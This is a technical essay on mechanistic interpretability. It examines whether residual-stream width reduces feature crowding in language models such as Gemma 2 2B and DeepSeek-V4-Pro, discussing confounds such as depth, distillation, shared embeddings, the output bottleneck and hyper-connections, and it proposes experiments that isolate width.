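| | Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width $d$ | 2,304 | 7,168 | 3.1 |
| Layers | 26 | 61 | 2.3 |
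| Total parameters | 2.6 billion | 1.6 trillion | about 610 |
| Parameters in use at one token | 2.6 billion | 49 billion | 19 |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 33 trillion | 16.5 |
| Vocabulary | 256,128 | about 128,000 | 0.5 |
| Parallel residual streams | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Each of the other rows can imitate an effect of width or hide one.

### Training data, parameters and depth

A fact that occurs once in 10 billion tokens appears about 200 times in Gemma's training text and 3,300 times in DeepSeek's. If a probe finds the fact only in the larger model, Gemma may have had too few dimensions to store it or too few examples to learn it. Parameter count also matters, even when the training text is the same. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the predictions of Pythia models with how often each token followed a given string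 in their training data, and found that the agreement generally improved with model size.

More data and parameters can also hide a benefit of width, if the larger model fills its extra dimensions with extra features.

Depth has a less obvious effect, because a feature doesn't have to stay in the stream until the last layer. A later layer can remove it by adding the opposite vector. Suppose a model with $L$ layers computes $n$ features in total and each one stays in the stream for $\tau$ layers. A researcher who examines one layer then finds, on average,

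$$\frac{n\,\tau}{L\,d}$$

features per dimension. The layers of a conventional transformer have about $12Ld^2$ parameters, so doubling the width at a fixed parameter count leaves a quarter of the layers. If features stay for a fixed number of layers, the wider model has twice as many per dimension. If they stay for a fixed share of the depth, it has half as many. Without knowing how long features last, we can't predict even the direction of the change.

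Superposition and scaling laws appear to conflict. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model's loss depends only weakly on its shape. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. If two models with equal loss on the same text learn the same features, the wider, shallower one must pack more features into each coordinate, because it has fewer coordinates across all its layers. Denser packing requires sparser features, but sparsity depends on the text, which is the same for both models.

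The contradiction disappears if any of its assumptions fails. Adding up coordinates across layers makes sense only if each feature occupies a single layer. Models with equal loss can also learn different features, since even small networks trained on modular arithmetic find different algorithms for the same task. And the deeper model may have unused capacity, in which case the shallower one can pack its features more densely without sparser features.

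### Distillation and the shared token table

According to the Gemma Team's report, the 2B and 9B models learned by distillation, while the 27B model learned by ordinary next-token prediction. In ordinary training, the target is the one token that came next. In distillation, a larger model, the teacher, supplies a probability for every token $v$, and the student minimises

$$-\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\ln p_{\text{student}}(v).$$

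Comparing Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 27B changes the training target as well as the width, because the 2B model was distilled from a larger teacher model and the 27B model was trained to predict the next token. The teacher's probabilities carry more information about each context than a single token does, so distillation might lead a small model to learn more features than its size suggests. In toy networks, changing only the loss can determine whether the network shares its neurons among features or drops some of the features.

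Guha's measure of embedding overlap is high for the 2B and 9B models but low for the 27B model. The training target also changes between 9B and 27B, so the drop could be mistaken for an effect of width. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Google trained every size of Gemma 3 with it, and the 12B and 27B versions still have low scores of 0.086 and 0.074.

The vocabulary is another confound. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) lists Gemma 2 2B at 2,614,636,800 parameters. The embedding table, shared between input and output, accounts for 590 million of them, or 23%, which leaves about 2 billion in the layers. In the 27B model, the table accounts for about 4% of the parameters.

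Sharing the table also forces two features into one direction. The vector for "cat" has to mark "cat" as the current token at the input and raise the probability of "cat" as the next token at the output. In models with separate input and output matrices, Guha found that a token's two vectors are largely perpendicular. A wider stream with the same shared table would have the same conflict, so an SAE latent in Gemma that responds to both meanings could be mistaken for a symptom of crowding.

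Guha's list includes five models with a width of 2,048. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-3B, which each use one table for both input and output embeddings, have overlap scores of 0.282 and 0.210. The other three use separate tables and score between 0.063 and 0.074. The overlap therefore varies more than fourfold among models of the same width. Sharing a table doesn't fully explain the overlap either, since Gemma 2 27B also does this and has a low score.

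### How many of its dimensions does a model use?

A stream with 2,304 coordinates may vary mostly along far fewer directions. A common measure of its effective dimension is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines as

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the stream along its $i$-th principal direction. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. Variances of 98, 1 and 1 give 1.04, because nearly all of the variation lies along one direction.

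If feature directions were random but spread unevenly in this way, their mean squared overlap would be $1/PR$ instead of $1/d$. The interference noise from $k$ active features would then be $\sqrt{k/PR}$, so a wider stream would reduce it only if the effective dimension $PR$ also grew.

The effective number of dimensions in the residual stream, as measured by participation ratio, does not seem to grow with width. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports participation ratios for eight base models with widths up to 8,192. In the part of the stream that most directly drives the next-token prediction, the ratios lie between 2.9 and 7.2 and show no consistent increase with width. In the rest of the stream, they range from 33 to 65 and do not grow with width either.

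The text and the training seem to matter more than width. With different prompts, the ratio in the prediction-related part rose from about 4 to about 14. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), small transformers with widths of 60, 120 and 240 learned to predict sequences from the same artificial process, and the number of directions needed to capture 80% or 95% of the variance was about the same at all three widths. *DOTResize* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B needs far fewer directions than Llama 3.1 8B to capture 99% of the variance in many early layers, though both models have a width of 4,096.

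Directions with little variance can still affect a model's predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after the third block. Keeping only the 256 directions with the most variance preserved about 99.9% of the total, but perplexity was 145. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain, so lower is better. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a perplexity of 29.3 for an intact GPT-2.

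That study also measured how many final-layer dimensions six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen families need to come within 5% of their intact perplexity. All six needed 70–90% of their width, however concentrated the variance was. This measure is more relevant to crowding than the participation ratio, because a weak feature takes up a direction just as a strong one does. If the same range held for Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they would need about 1,600–2,100 and 5,000–6,500 dimensions respectively, and the ratio of their nominal widths would be a fair guide to how much more room the wider model has for features.

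*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) analyses gradients, which describe sensitivity to small changes in the stream, at layer 13 of a Gemma model with 2,304 dimensions. The leading 128 directions hold 63% of the squared gradient, and 681 directions, or 30% of the width, hold 95%. In the wider Mistral-7B, the leading 128 hold 99%. The paper suggests that the mix of training data explains such differences better than architecture or scale. The number of features can exceed 681, because features can overlap within these directions and also lie outside them.

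### The output bottleneck

A narrow stream also restricts a model's predictions, independently of any crowding in the middle layers. The model computes a score for each of its $V$ tokens from the $d$ numbers in the final state. A table of these scores for many contexts has at most $d$ linearly independent rows, so a model with $d$ much smaller than $V$ can't produce every possible set of predictions. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

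Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot's *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) investigates how narrow a model can be before the limited rank of its output matrix hurts its predictions. They froze several pretrained models and trained new output matrices of restricted rank on top. Perplexity got noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. This agreed with results from the Pythia models, where those with up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training. Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are well above that threshold. However, when Godey and colleagues estimated next-token probabilities from counts of five-token sequences, the error of a low-rank approximation became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions.

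Izzo's later result suggests that the limit on possible predictions does not hold back models of Gemma's width. He fitted scores of rank 2,560 to the observed next-token frequencies of about 84,000 strings, without a transformer. The scores matched those frequencies far better than the predictions of any trained Pythia model did, including the largest. But a trained model has to handle far more than 84,000 contexts, and Izzo leaves open whether the fit would still be good on a larger sample.

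The bottleneck may do more harm during training. The error signal has one number per token in the vocabulary, and the output matrix compresses it to $d$ dimensions before it reaches the other layers. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that this step loses 95–99% of the signal's length in five model families. The cosine between the full signal and the surviving part was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

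Much of this loss comes from geometry. For a signal in a random direction, the cosine would be about $\sqrt{d/V}$, which is 0.09 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's greater width accounts for a factor of 1.8 in that 2.5-fold difference, and its smaller vocabulary accounts for a factor of 1.4.

To measure the effect on learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same stack of six layers, all 4,096 dimensions wide, and varied only the rank of the output matrix, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with a sixteenth of the training tokens. Raising the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 still improved the average benchmark score by 0.55 points. Parameter counts ranged only from 1.8 to 2.0 billion, so other differences between the models confound this comparison much less than they would one between released models.

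A narrow model could learn fewer features because its training signal is poorer, even if its residual stream has room for more, and the result would look like crowding.

### Architectures that separate size from width

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts, six of which run on any given token, and one more expert that runs on every token. All experts read from and write to the same residual stream, so adding experts increases what the model can compute without making the stream wider.

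The total number of features $n$ could then grow a lot while the number active at one token, $k$, barely changes. Superposition is least harmful in that situation, because interference depends mainly on $k/d$. A stream of 7,168 dimensions may therefore be enough for a model with hundreds of times Gemma's parameters.

These models also make it easy to check claims about width. For example, if a concept is easier to detect in Qwen3-Next-80B than in Gemma 2 2B, a wider residual stream can't be the reason, because Qwen3-Next-80B's is narrower.

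The parallel streams of hyper-connections loosen the link in another way. With $X_\ell$ as a matrix whose rows are the streams before sublayer $\ell$, the update in *DeepSeek-V4* is

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\,\mathcal{F}_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell).$$

Here $A_\ell$ forms the blend that the sublayer $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ reads, $C_\ell$ distributes its output, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams' old contents.

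*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that training with an unrestricted $B_\ell$ was unstable. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the combined mixing over many layers amplified signals by up to 3,000 times. The paper's remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires the entries of $B_\ell$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1, so that mixing can only average the streams. With four streams, the method adds 6.7% to training time. DeepSeek uses it in both released V4 models, Flash and Pro.

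The constraint limits how much separate storage the streams provide. Suppose each stream keeps 90% of its contents at every sublayer and takes the other 10% equally from the other three. Any difference between two streams shrinks by 13% per sublayer, so only 6% remains after 20 sublayers. A feature that an early layer wrote to one stream would by then be almost equally strong in all four. The streams can hold different contents for long only if $B_\ell$ hardly mixes them. No published measurement seems to show how V4's features are divided among its streams.

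Xie and colleagues tested the unrestricted version and found that learned hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, with 0.022 of that coming from learned mixing alone. The sublayers stayed the same size, so more flexible storage between layers can help even when each sublayer's input is no wider.

### Trading depth against width at a fixed budget

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained transformers in 152 configurations, with 12 parameter budgets from 0.3 to 50 million. Within each budget they varied depth and width, and adjusted the size of the MLPs to keep the parameter count within 0.5% of the target. The depth with the lowest validation loss rose from 6 layers in the smallest budget to 40 in the largest. A curve fitted to all the configurations gives a preferred depth of

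$$L^* \approx 5.3\left(\frac{P}{10^6}\right)^{0.46},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. The preferred width then grows roughly as $P^{0.27}$. At these sizes, extra parameters were better spent on depth than on width alone.

The formula doesn't extend to real language models. For the 2 billion parameters in Gemma 2 2B's layers, it would give about 170 layers, while the model has 26. That is an extrapolation by a factor of 40, and Sun and colleagues make no claim about large-scale training. Their models also process text byte by byte, with a vocabulary of 256, so the experiment can't show how much width a vocabulary of 256,128 requires.

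The study also introduces a measure that it calls gradient superposition. Let $J$ be the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input coordinate. Sun and colleagues average $J^{\top}J$ over many texts to get a matrix $G$, and take the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$F = \lVert G\rVert_F, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}J\big].$$

An off-diagonal entry of $G$ is large when changes to two inputs have similar effects on the output. Within each parameter budget of 10 million or more, configurations with lower loss also had lower $F$, with correlations of at least 0.95. This relationship did not appear at 1 and 1.6 million parameters. Sun and colleagues suggest that good shapes amplify errors less. They proved a version of this for linear regression but did not test it by changing the amplification in a language model.

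$F$ combines the strength of responses with their overlap, so it does not count features. A network that reads one input with strength 2 has $F = 4$, while a network that reads two inputs separately, each with strength 1, has only $F = \sqrt2$ despite having more features. A network that ignores its input has $F = 0$. In one toy experiment, always predicting the average input gave almost the same error as the trained network (0.992 against 0.993). A low $F$ in a wide model is therefore not evidence that its features are less crowded.

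### A test that would isolate width

Guha calls for experiments that vary only width, which isn't fully possible because any two of width, depth and parameter count determine the third in a conventional transformer. Researchers could change the size of the MLPs to keep depth and parameter count fixed as width varies, but then the models would also differ in MLP size. The table gives three sets of models that researchers could train on the same text in the same order.

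| Held fixed | Widths | Layers | MLP neurons per layer | Parameters in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,152; 2,304; 4,608 | 96; 24; 6 | 4 per dimension | 1.5 billion each |
| Depth | 1,152; 2,304; 4,608 | 24 each | 4 per dimension | 0.4; 1.5; 6.1 billion |
| Both | 1,152; 2,304; 3,456 | 24 each | 25,344; 9,216; 2,304 | 1.5 billion each |

If interference falls with width in all three sets, width is the likely cause, since the other changes differ from set to set. If interference falls only when depth is fixed and parameters grow, the extra parameters are the better explanation. The models should have separate input and output matrices, and every output matrix should have rank 1,152, as in Godey and Artzi's design, so that the output bottleneck is the same at every width.

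Researchers would also need to know which features the models should contain. They could add several thousand invented facts to the training text at known frequencies, then use probes to test which facts each model represents and how much a probe's reading for one fact changes when other facts are present.

The models' SAEs would need to be compared in two ways. One is to use the same number of latents for every model, but the reconstruction error may then be larger in the wider streams, and some features could be left in that error. The other is to enlarge the dictionaries until the error is equal, but this gives the wider model more latents, which can cause feature splitting. A difference in purity or splitting would be convincing if it appeared in both comparisons. Several training runs per shape would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

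### Which findings on Gemma 2 2B should carry over?

If a concept such as French text has a direction in Gemma 2 2B, a frontier model probably has one for it too. The frontier model has seen more examples, and its wider stream makes the direction easier to separate from others if the number of active features is similar. The vector itself won't transfer, because the two models have different coordinates and a different number of them. The best layer may also differ. If the frontier model uses hyper-connections, a researcher has to choose whether to look for the direction in the individual streams or in a sublayer's blended input. A failure to find a direction in Gemma is much less likely to carry over, because Gemma may have had too little data or too few parameters to learn the concept.

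If a latent in Gemma 2 2B is impure, for instance because it fires on both French text and recipes, researchers should not assume that a frontier model mixes the same two concepts. The cause could be chance overlap between feature directions, which does less harm in a wider residual stream if the number of active features does not increase. It could also be the SAE's sparsity penalty, a dictionary that is too small, or a correlation in the training text, none of which depends on width. Researchers can test this in Gemma by training a probe for French with recipes in other languages among the negative examples. If the probe does not fire on those recipes, the two concepts are separable in the residual stream and the SAE has mixed them. SAE latents in a wider model can also be impure, because absorption and combined latents can occur even when feature directions do not overlap.

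The dictionary size that is sufficient for Gemma 2 2B will probably differ from the size a frontier model needs, both in number of latents and as a ratio to width. The required size could fall, as it did for instruction-following latents between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For a much larger model it is more likely to rise, because the model has probably learned rarer features. A researcher would have to enlarge the dictionary on the new model until each concept of interest, including the rare ones, has its own latents.
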